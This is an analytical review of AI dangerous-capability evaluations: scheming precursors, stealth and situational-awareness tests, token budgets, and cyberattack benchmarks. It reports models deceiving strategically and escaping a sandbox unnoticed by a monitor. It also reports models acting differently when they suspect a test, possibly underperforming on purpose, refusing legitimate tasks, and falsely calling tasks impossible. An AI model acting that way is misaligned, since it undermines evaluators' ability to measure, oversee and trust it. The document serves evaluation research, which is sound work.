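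Mertens and colleagues have some evidence that whether models improve on short tasks before long ones depends on the source of the improvement. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same period by much more on short tasks than on long ones, whereas newer models beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. A developer whose past gains came from size might therefore expect performance on short tasks to improve well before performance on long ones, and then see both improve together after a change in training.

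Ruan and colleagues' sample was more varied than most and included models trained mainly on code, yet three components still described it well. But they stopped collecting new models for their check on 1 September 2024, shortly before OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Their successful predictions are therefore little evidence on whether the order of skills is the same in models trained this way.

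Howe's advice to re-certify an alarm after a change in training method also applies to the order of skills. Developers can follow it by running both the precursor and the harder task on checkpoints from the first model they train with the new method.

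## A direct test of precursors for scheming

An order of skills that holds for programming or exam questions may not hold for a dangerous capability. In July 2025, Apollo Research published a check of whether one holds for scheming. It had built precursor tasks for scheming in May 2024 and direct tests by December of that year, so it could run both on the same 22 models and see whether the precursor results would have given warning of the direct test results.

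Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's. A model that hides its mistakes to get its developer to release it is scheming, but it would only be unreliable if it made the same mistakes openly.

### The two sets of tests

The precursor tests came in two groups. In the self-reasoning tests, a model has to reason about itself to complete a task. In one of these, which Apollo took from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, the model has to write an email containing a certain word and must work out that something is altering its output. In the theory-of-mind tests, the model has to keep track of what somebody else knows. For example, it orders supplies for a party where the user will learn a baby's sex, and must use a doctor's email to choose the right supplies without revealing the sex to the user.

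Both skills resemble early steps in the gradient towards scheming that Pistillo and Stix describe. Apollo never published the tests, but relied on them for the assessment of GPT-4o that appears in OpenAI's safety documentation.

The later tests target scheming directly. The model receives a goal and then discovers that the goal conflicts with what its developers or users want. The testers record whether the model deceives those people or works against them.

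Every test has easy, medium and hard versions, with more hints in the easier ones. In the easy version of the party task, the user explains at length that they must not find out the baby's sex by accident. In the hard version, the user asks only that it be a surprise.

Each model worked as a simple agent with the tools it needed and made 100 attempts at every test. At that number, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points, so random variation between attempts explains little of what Apollo found. The sample of models is a bigger limitation, because it includes only 22 and companies train them in similar ways, as with the released models discussed earlier.

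### Difficulty and general ability

Apollo first checked whether the harder versions really were harder. Going from easy to medium, they mostly were:

| | Easier version scored higher | Equal scores | Harder version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor tests | 75.9% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Scheming tests | 55.3% | 36.8% | 7.9% |

From medium to hard, far more of the scores were equal, because many models scored zero on both versions. Apollo took this as an early sign that its hardest precursors were too hard compared with the scheming tests. This is a serious fault because a precursor that is harder than the capability it is meant to predict will give a late warning, even if both depend on exactly the same skill.

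The second check compared the scores with a general intelligence index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and 0.412 for the scheming tests. Squaring these gives the share of variation associated with general ability, about 67% for the precursors and 17% for scheming. The scheming correlation was not statistically significant. If the calculation included all 22 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

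Apollo designed the precursors as necessary components, but their scores closely resembled those of a correlated indicator. Two thirds of what they measured was general ability, which a developer can measure more easily with ordinary benchmarks. Since general ability was only weakly related to the scheming scores, most of the predictive power would have had to come from the remaining third.

### The search for a working alert

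Next, Apollo looked for an alert threshold that would have worked. It paired each of ten possible thresholds on the precursor tests with each of ten on the scheming tests, which made 100 pairs at each level of difficulty.

Suppose a developer sends an alert when a model averages at least 30% on the precursors, and worries about any model that schemes in more than 10% of runs. The developer would miss a model that scores 20% on the precursors and schemes in 25% of runs. An alert for a model that scores 60% and schemes in 2% of runs would count as a false alarm, although it could prove to be an early warning if the model's successor schemes.

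Some pairs of thresholds produced few misses, but often for a trivial reason. One pair used 32% for the precursors and 85% for scheming. Only a model that schemed in more than 85% of runs could count as a miss, and a developer would want a warning long before a model schemed that often.

Pairs are more useful when the precursor threshold is at least as high as the scheming threshold. If a precursor comes first, models should do well on it while they still score low on scheming. Apollo found misses at many of these pairs and judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

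The search also favored the precursors, because Apollo could look through 300 pairs already knowing the models' scheming scores, whereas a developer in May 2024 would have had to choose one pair without them. Even a pair with no misses would prove little with so few models. If five of the 22 models exceeded the scheming threshold and all five had set off the alert, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

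Apollo also checked whether models scored higher on the precursors than on the scheming tests at the same level of difficulty. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. Apollo presents this as a check on whether the precursor abilities appear first, but it compares scores rather than dates, and the two sets of tests have no common scale. Adding a hint to every precursor would have raised the scores and made the warning look earlier, even with the same models. Measuring lead time would require sorting the models by release date and counting the months between the first model to pass the precursors and the first to scheme.

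### A good precursor can have a low R²

The last analysis used straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, both within and across difficulty levels. Apollo found low values of R², the share of the variation in scheming scores that the line accounts for. Easy precursors predicted easy scheming tests better than medium precursors predicted medium tests or hard precursors predicted hard ones. A real forecast would have done even worse, since nobody could have known in advance which scheming tests would be the most predictable.

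A low R², like the imperfect correlation discussed earlier, is weaker evidence against a precursor than it seems. Take six invented models:

| Model | Precursor score | Scheming score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0% |
| B | 50% | 0% |
| C | 100% | 0% |
| D | 100% | 0% |
| E | 100% | 50% |
| F | 100% | 100% |

This precursor is excellent. Both models that scheme have a perfect score on it, and the perfect scores of two models that don't scheme yet provide the early warning. But a developer who judged precursors by R² would reject it, because the best straight line accounts for only 18% of the variation in scheming. The fit is poor because the precursor scores stop rising before the scheming scores start.

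The misses in the threshold search are therefore the more damaging result, since no choice of curve can explain them away.

### Why the hard versions failed

Apollo concluded that the easy versions were somewhat useful as predictors and the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Its explanation is that the hard precursors typically depended on a single unexpected insight. A model writing an email almost never has reason to suspect that something is changing its words. Without a hint, even very capable models often didn't check, and scored zero.

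So the hard version mostly measured whether a model happened to look. The skill it was meant to test, a model's reasoning about itself, is needed only after that. The easy version provides the insight and tests how the model uses it, which is probably closer to what scheming requires. Also, when nearly every model scores zero, the scores don't distinguish a weak model from one that is one insight short of passing.

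The tasks compared as "hard" also differed in how much help they gave the model. In Apollo's example of a hard scheming test, the model still receives strong encouragement to pursue its goal and to reason aloud before acting, while the hard email task gave no hints.

This matters because developers may trust the hard version more, as the purer test of what a model can do unaided. A developer who looked only at the hard precursors could have seen scores of zero on all of them for models that already schemed when tested directly. The most likely explanation for this false reassurance is that the test missed a skill the model had. Another possibility is that the model schemed by a route that didn't need the skill. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

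### Ability mixed with willingness

Apollo accepts that the scheming tests measure both a model's ability to scheme and its inclination to, so they may not be good enough as tests of capability. If one model tries to scheme in 10% of runs and succeeds in 90% of those attempts, it will score 9%. A less able model that tries in 60% of runs and succeeds in half of those attempts will score 30%. Because the less able model scores higher, a precursor that measured ability perfectly would seem to predict badly.

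This could explain much of the low R², as well as the weak correlation between scheming and general ability. It could also explain false alarms, since a capable model with no inclination to scheme will pass the precursors and then behave well. A model that recognises the test may do the same. It explains misses less well, because a model that schemes has shown both the ability and the willingness. If its precursor score is low, the precursor is probably at fault.

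Models might also have scored lower on some precursor tasks because they were unwilling to do them. The email task involves a safety filter, and a cautious model could decline to interfere with it even if it fully understood the situation.

Apollo doubts that better design can fully solve this. It thinks a model's ability to scheme is increasingly hard to separate from its inclination to scheme, although the distinction may still make sense for automated AI research or sabotage.

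Apollo calls its work a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from it. Both sets of tests could have been better, and other precursors might not share the problem. These cautions are fair, since this was a single back-test of 22 models. Still, Apollo had chosen sensible components and had already used the tests in a real assessment, and only the comparison with a direct test revealed the fault. Most developers who rely on precursors for weapons or cyberattacks are much less able to make that comparison. For scheming, at least, other evaluators could repeat it with modest resources, and they would learn more if they set the alert threshold beforehand.

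### Google DeepMind's tests of stealth and situational awareness

Google DeepMind uses a related set of tests to argue that a model could not do severe harm by scheming, and so could be released without special protections against that risk. Apollo, by contrast, wanted to know when to raise an alarm.

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google expects the most important threats from a misaligned model to be sabotage of computer code, research, and people's decisions. It argues that a model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm in any of these ways. If so, a model that lacks either one is safe in this respect, whatever its intentions.

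The suite has 11 challenges for situational awareness and four for stealth. In one awareness challenge, the model must identify a restriction in its own settings as the reason it can't finish its task. In one stealth challenge, the model works in customer support under rules that slow it down, with occasional checks on whether it follows them. Its score depends partly on how well it understands the checks.

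Google gives the model an objective that conflicts with the rules and tells it to pursue that objective. This partly avoids the difficulty Apollo had with willingness. A model that would never deceive anybody unprompted can still show that it knows how, unless it refuses the task.

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Google tested a similar earlier version of the model, giving it 50 attempts at each challenge and prompting it to reason step by step and reflect on its progress. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, the forerunner of the stealth tracked capability level, and so had not reached the stricter Level 2.

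This conclusion was important because there was already some evidence that the model was willing to deceive. Outside evaluators had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts reviewed the finding and thought users might occasionally encounter such behaviour. But Google considered it very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness.

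The argument's claim about necessity is more careful than most because it is based on what specific ways of doing harm would require. If a model would need the stealth of a top human to do that harm, there was a reasonable margin of safety, since Gemini 3 Pro failed three of four challenges that are presumably easier than real sabotage. The argument has the same weakness that Apollo's hard precursors exposed. Many of the awareness challenges depend on the model realising that it can give itself abilities it did not start with, and a model may fail to realise this in a test but do so in ordinary use.

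The trend in the scores is another reason for caution. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on many of the challenges, and much lower on one of the stealth challenges. Yet outside testers who examined sabotage of AI research more directly found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at it than earlier Gemini models, though it did not consistently succeed at complex sabotage with many steps.

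Google considered the outside results consistent with its own. They agree on the level of danger, since no model in either set of tests could reliably carry out complex sabotage. They agree less well on the direction of change. Ability at research sabotage, one of Google's three threats, rose while scores on its supposed components stayed roughly flat. One comparison between two generations of model is weak evidence, but we would expect this result if the challenges did not measure some of the relevant skill.

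Google called this approach exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk, so nobody outside the company could say how many of the 15 challenges a model would have to solve before the argument from inability failed. Google considered its tests of AI research ability the more mature way to manage the danger from misaligned models.

### From four challenges to 14

Gemini 3 Pro solved four of the 15 challenges in November 2025, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 14 of them in October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon must therefore have solved at least three of the four stealth challenges and at least 10 of the 11 situational awareness challenges.

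The result does not establish that Gemini 4 Argon could do severe harm by scheming. Google's standard is the stealth of a top human, and a model could solve these challenges and still fall well short of that. But the suite can no longer show that Gemini 4 Argon does fall short. Only one challenge remains unsolved, so the tests will reveal very little about the next model, except that it is at least as good as this one.

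Google therefore needs a different argument for models at this level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against the stealth tracked capability level. It also contains a "holistic" assessment of the risk of losing control, with its own list of key assumptions, and an alignment assessment. The alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and gaming the specification (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose).

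Google's framework allows for this kind of change. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the tracked level can still be acceptable if its security is adequate and Google judges either that safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level or that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities such harm would require.

The second condition replaces "it could not" with "it would not", which is harder to establish. When testing ability, evaluators can at least use instructions, tools and repeated attempts to draw out the best a model can do. To test inclination, they have to observe the model behaving as it would in real use, which is difficult if it can tell it is being tested. The condition would also have been hard for Gemini 3 Pro to meet, given the deception that the outside evaluators found.

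The first condition depends on safeguards that work against a model with considerable stealth. Google gives the example of monitoring a model's written reasoning in high-risk uses. In November 2025, Google found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts contained comprehensible reasoning and 99.85% contained reasoning informative about the model's output. These figures are encouraging, but they describe a model that had solved one of four stealth challenges. Google cautioned that the readability of such reasoning may be fragile, so it has to be measured again for each stronger model.

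The suite would have been useful as an early warning only with an alert threshold well below its maximum score. If Google had set the threshold at eight of the 15 challenges, and scores had risen steadily over the 11 months between the two reports, the alert would have come after about four and a half months. That would have left six and a half months before a model solved 14, which is enough time to build and test a monitoring system if work starts at once. But steady progress is doubtful, because scores had barely moved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. If most of the gain came with a single model, the first model to score above eight could have been the one that solved 14.

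## Failed runs and the obstacles that hide ability

Apollo's hardest precursors produced low scores because they required a single insight that even capable models often missed. A model can also fail a well-chosen task because a tool broke, or because the model refused or ran out of time. These are incidental failures, which have some cause other than a lack of the skill being tested. Automatic scoring counts them like any other failure, so they can keep a model below an alert threshold it would otherwise cross.

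### What transcripts reveal

To find out why a run failed, evaluators read its transcript, which records the instructions, the model's comments, its tool commands and their results. METR distinguishes real failures from spurious ones, which slightly more elicitation effort would remove. If a model writes a correct program but saves it under the wrong name, the failure is clearly spurious.

Other cases are harder to classify, such as the early GPT-4 runs in which the model kept repeating a failed action. Software that interrupted such loops might allow some of those runs to succeed. But long tasks require recovering from mistakes, so it seems fairer to count most of these failures as a real lack of ability.

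Sorting failed runs also takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. When METR tested OpenAI's o1, many of the failures still looked fixable even after some work on the agent's tools and prompts. Ten days was apparently not long enough to resolve them, so METR couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models, has published a much larger review, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. It covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Staff first read a selection of failed runs from ten tasks, then measured features of all the transcripts, such as their length.

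The measurements showed that about 30% of the transcripts from one model, which AISI labelled B4, were around 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. B4 usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never really attempted.

AISI counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. This rule would have made refusals almost harmless if B4 had refused at random in 30% of runs, because the chance of it refusing all ten attempts at a task would have been about six in a million. But the refusals seem to have been concentrated on particular tasks, where extra attempts do little to help. In a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, B4 hardly used its programming tools on seven.

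Other models gave up. One ended a run with a long message that began "My dearest friend" and attributed the failure to a lack of access to critical files. A reviewer can't simply trust such an explanation, because the files may have been available. For three models, 20% to 60% of messages on unsolved tasks were claims that the task was impossible, requests for information, or instructions to the user. AISI thought different prompts might get some models to use their tools more, but had not tested how many more tasks they would then solve.

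Reading every transcript by hand is impractical, so evaluators increasingly use another model to do it. AISI paid about £30 to check 90 failed runs for one type of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100 if they were equally long. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared such scanners with human graders. A scanner using GPT-5.4 caught 74% of the broken-tool cases that people confirmed, while one using Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 17%. Both figures are rough because there were few confirmed cases. The published scores imply that only about one in six of the GPT-5.4 scanner's flags was right.

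The scanners often lacked context. CORE-Bench, a test of whether models can reproduce published research, deliberately leaves out software packages that the model must install, and a scanner could mistake this for a fault. But CORE-Bench also had real problems with ambiguous instructions. It marked "light blue" wrong when the expected colour of a line was "blue", and didn't say how many digits a numerical answer needed.

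Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts an evaluator should check. Suppose a fault affects 5% of runs and a human reviewer notices it 80% of the time. The chance of reading 75 transcripts without noticing it once is

(1 − 0.05 × 0.8)^75 ≈ 5%.

Seventy-five clean transcripts are reasonable evidence that the fault affects fewer than 5% of runs. If the scanner catches only half the cases, the same conclusion requires about 120. This is manageable, at least for a reviewer who knows which fault to look for.

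### An alert that depends on 20 runs

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a precursor task and succeeds in 30. Reviewers read the 70 failures and judge 20 of them incidental. The developer has set the alert threshold at 35%.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Calculation | Success rate | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30/100 | 30% | No |
| Drop them | 30/80 | 37.5% | Yes |
| Assume all would have succeeded | 50/100 | 50% | Yes |

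Counting the 20 runs as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of them. Dropping them assumes that it would have succeeded as often as in the other 80. The second assumption is reasonable if a server crashed at random, but less so if the runs hit a token limit, because the tasks that use the most tokens tend to be the hardest. If only two of the 20 would have succeeded, the true rate is 32% and no alert is due, but if five or more would have, the alert should go out.

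A single borderline judgement by the reviewers can also decide whether there is an alert. If the developer drops incidental failures and the reviewers find 14, the success rate is 30/86, or 34.9%. If they find 15, it is 30/85, or 35.3%. Chance can matter even more, because a model whose true success rate is 35% will succeed in 30 or fewer of 100 independent runs about one time in six.

The best solution is to fix the faults and repeat the 20 runs. If there isn't time, the 50% figure is safer for an early warning, because an alert only leads to closer study. The developer should choose which rule to use before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards would mean deciding whether to have an alert.

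The gap can be much wider in practice. In a recent AISI test, researchers told a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to break out of a weakly protected simulated sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while a monitoring program watched its actions. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the model refused in 64% of runs, even though its safeguards were switched off. It escaped unnoticed in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs. That share would be 80% if it had also escaped unnoticed in every run it refused. It makes sense for AISI to report the 45% as a measure of ability, but the 16% is the relevant figure for how often the model did what it was told.

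Correcting only the failures can only raise scores. Some successes should not count either, because the model took an unintended shortcut or the automatic check was too lenient. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined agents' work on 18 real software tasks and found that they often wrote code that worked correctly but was hard to use as it was, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. Reviewers should therefore read a sample of successful runs too.

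### How much a token limit hides

Most tests of agents cap the number of tokens a model may use, which keeps costs down and makes scores comparable. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference, because models usually got stuck well before reaching it. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that newer models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

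AISI found that success rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubles. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the alert threshold were 15%, this model would reach it at about 7 million tokens, but a developer who stopped testing at 2 million would see a model far below the threshold.

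A cap also distorts measurements of task length. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14. A sevenfold error would exceed the hypothetical developer's fivefold buffer.

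The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a developer measured a doubling time of four months with the smaller budget, the same difference would shorten it to two and a half months with the larger one. With tests every three months and three months to respond, the developer would then need to set the alert for 40-hour tasks at about 7.6 hours instead of 14.

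AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap in some tests because, it says, success rates on its narrow tasks are too high without the cap to calculate time horizons. This is a fair reason to keep the cap for comparing models, but a capped score should not be used to rule out a dangerous capability.

Gains also vary greatly by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

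| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

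Tokens still matter in software, where the gains were small but the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model stopped improving within the small usual budget. The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

Nobody has established how far spending more tokens can improve results. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr writes that METR does not know the limits, though the approach seems well suited to large software projects that an agent can split into parts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% with no plateau, and that the person running the model needed no particular technical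 skill.

In tests for misuse, the budget should at least match what an attacker could spend. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which even a petty criminal could afford. Evaluators face a larger expense in repeating the runs across many tasks and models.

### Remedies and what they cost

Letting a model submit more than one answer is the easiest remedy. In experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions within a run raised scores by between 6 points (on FrontierMath) and 17 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't. These figures count a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. On most benchmarks, scores were lower if only the first or last answer counted, and on HealthBench the models often reached a good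 answer and then made it worse.

Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat. An attacker trying to break into a computer can usually see whether an attempt worked. Someone following a model's advice on growing a pathogen may not learn of a mistake until weeks later, and even then may not know which step caused it. So an evaluator could reasonably allow many checked attempts in a hacking test but only a few in a biology test.

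Better tools can have a larger effect, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo on memory errors, but somebody has to build them. AISI's long runs required a tool that summarises earlier work so that the model doesn't run out of room for new text. New tools also make it harder to tell how much of a new model's higher score came from the model itself, and AISI could not separate the two effects precisely. Running an older model with the same tools helps, but it adds to the cost of testing.

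Hints are quick to write but easy to misuse. Telling the model which file format the scorer accepts removes an incidental obstacle without making the problem easier. But telling it where the flaw in a program lies does part of the work the test was meant to measure. Evaluators should therefore report scores both with and without such hints.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use unfamiliar tools or to stop refusing. Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version, which they have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running influence campaigns, and it scored within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

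These versions are dangerous, since a thief would get a capable model with no tendency to refuse. Barnett and Thiergart argue that access to them gives evaluators a useful advantage over attackers, but only while security keeps attackers from getting them too. They also think elicitation is easier for misuse than for a model acting on its own, because evaluators testing for misuse have to do better than potential attackers, while a misaligned model might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

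### Models that recognise the test

The remedies so far assume that the model is trying. More tokens and better tools may not help if it deliberately underperforms, which it has a reason to do only if it thinks it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In one of the tests behind this finding, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技 also reports this figure.

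This is a direct problem for alignment tests, which examine how a model chooses to behave. Capability tests are less affected, because recognising a test doesn't itself reduce a model's ability. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low, and the model could suspect it is being tested at a different rate in capability tests. But developers can no longer rule out deliberate underperformance by arguing that such a model wouldn't know it was being tested.

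Whether suspicion changes what the model does matters more. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation of an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

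In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single environment. It also concerns honesty, and a model that cheats less when told it is being measured has not necessarily tried less hard. Still, a model that changes its behaviour this much in response to one sentence could in principle change its effort too.

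Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by running the same capability test with and without signs that it is a test. A large difference in scores would be a warning, though similar scores prove little if the model recognises the test either way. Evaluators can also detect crude underperformance from scores well below chance. A model that gets only 10 of 100 four-option questions right, when guessing would give about 25, almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss a more careful model, which would aim for 25.

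Fine-tuning is a stronger check, because training on correct answers may bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work where people can supply the answers, as with known software flaws. They don't think it could work for abilities beyond any human's, because nobody has examples to train on. Precursor tasks are easier to check this way, because testers usually know how to solve them and can write the examples.

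Transcripts may become less useful for explaining why a model failed a task. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any steps. The best earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student about six minutes. When a model that can do so much unwritten work fails a task, the transcript may contain a wrong answer but no evidence of whether the model was unable to do better or chose not to.

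## The record on cyberattack capability

Cyberattack capability has the clearest published record, because Google has tested several generations of Gemini models on related challenges and reported when they set off an alert. The first cyber alert came in spring 2025. By October 2026, Google could no longer rule out that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, had reached the critical capability level (CCL). The scores between those dates show whether the easier skills appeared first, and how far in advance.

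### Tests built from real attacks

Google's tests grew out of a study of how attackers already use AI. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence group had catalogued. They used these attempts and records of past break-ins to choose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through software flaws unknown to the software's makers. They split each attack into seven stages, from researching the target to stealing data or causing damage.

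They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, skill or money. They used data on how past breaches had unfolded and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage was relative to the others. If AI speeds up a bottleneck, people who lacked the resources for an attack may be able to mount one, whereas speeding up a stage that already needed little time, skill or money changes little.

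Google defined its CCL in the same terms. Under its 2025 definition, a model reached Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it could cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with using 2024 AI tools. That is a demanding standard. If an attack costs $100,000 and a single stage accounts for $70,000 of that, a model that made the stage free would cut the total to $30,000, a factor of only 3.3. A tenfold cut would mean removing $90,000, so AI would have to help with almost every expensive stage.

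Google therefore tested four skills: researching targets, building tools, using tools, and staying hidden during and after an operation. Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, supplied 50 capture-the-flag challenges that it had kept private, so models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Two only check that a model can follow instructions. The other 48 are easy (the level of a college student), medium (a graduate student) or hard (an experienced professional). Google calls the set its "key skills" benchmark.

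Failing these challenges can rule out some threats but not others. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), poor scores on an older set of hacking exercises could rule out a model that carries out whole attacks by itself, but not one that helps human attackers, because it might speed up a stage that the exercises didn't cover. The key skills benchmark narrows that gap by covering more of the stages, but estimating cost savings from the scores still relies on expert judgement. For its later threat modelling, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, but only one or two experts estimated the costs in each case.

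### The single-skill challenges

Each of the 50 challenges tests one bottleneck skill. The published scores are:

| Model | Easy (of 8) | Medium (of 28) | Hard (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 version | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 version | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 models, as reported in November 2025 | – | – | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | 11 |

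Gemini 2.0 Flash could issue only 30 commands per challenge, which probably lowered its scores. It made simple typing errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck in loops. It did best at staying hidden, succeeding 40% of the time, and worst at exploiting software flaws, at about 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that staying hidden depends less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

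The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four of the 12 hard challenges and set off the alert. Google has not published the score that triggers the alert, and the later Gemini 3 Pro report makes it harder to guess. That report says that solving 11 hard challenges "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", which suggests that a much lower score might not have. Google had revised its framework in the meantime and may have moved the threshold.

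The figure for the Gemini 2.5 models also rose from four to six between the two documents, without explanation. A different version of the model or a different number of attempts could account for the increase. Google counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds, and by November 2025 it was running between 10 and 200 attempts at each. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 10% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. More attempts could easily account for two extra challenges out of 12.

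Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, two of them by shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, found that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and concluded that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. Google therefore counted both; without them the score would be nine. This was the right way to err for an early warning, because counting a doubtful success just means some extra testing.

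### The whole-attack challenges

Only one hard challenge in the single-skill set remained unsolved, so Google could learn very little about the next model from that set. Google had expected this and had worked with the same firm on a harder set. Each new challenge simulates a whole attack with several stages that the model must complete in order, and the set covers all seven kinds of attack.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 new challenges from start to finish. Google concluded from this that the model was below the CCL, even though it was above the alert threshold. The conclusion was reasonable but rested on preliminary results and a small sample. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, a score of zero would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as about one in five. The score also counts only finished attacks,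 so it doesn't show how far the model got in each challenge.

The next published result, in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), was less informative. The card reports that the model was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro and met the alert threshold but had not reached the CCL. It gives no score on the whole-attack challenges. Zvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, complained that Google had run its frontier safety tests but published only a quick summary. The complaint is fair, because this was when the score was most likely to start rising from zero, and outsiders could have used it to judge how fast it was rising.

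The Gemini generation before Gemini 4 solved five of the 12 whole-attack challenges. Gemini 4 Argon solved all of them, and Google could no longer rule out that the model had reached the CCL.

The test set had 13 challenges a year earlier. If Google dropped one because it was broken, the change is harmless. If Argon could not solve the missing challenge, its score on the original set would be 12 out of 13. Either way, the conclusion barely changes, because dangerous capability is no easier to rule out in a model that solves 92% of the simulated attacks than in one that solves them all. The missing challenge does matter for the trend, because five out of 12 and five out of 13 are different rates and nobody outside Google can confirm that the other 12 challenges stayed the same.

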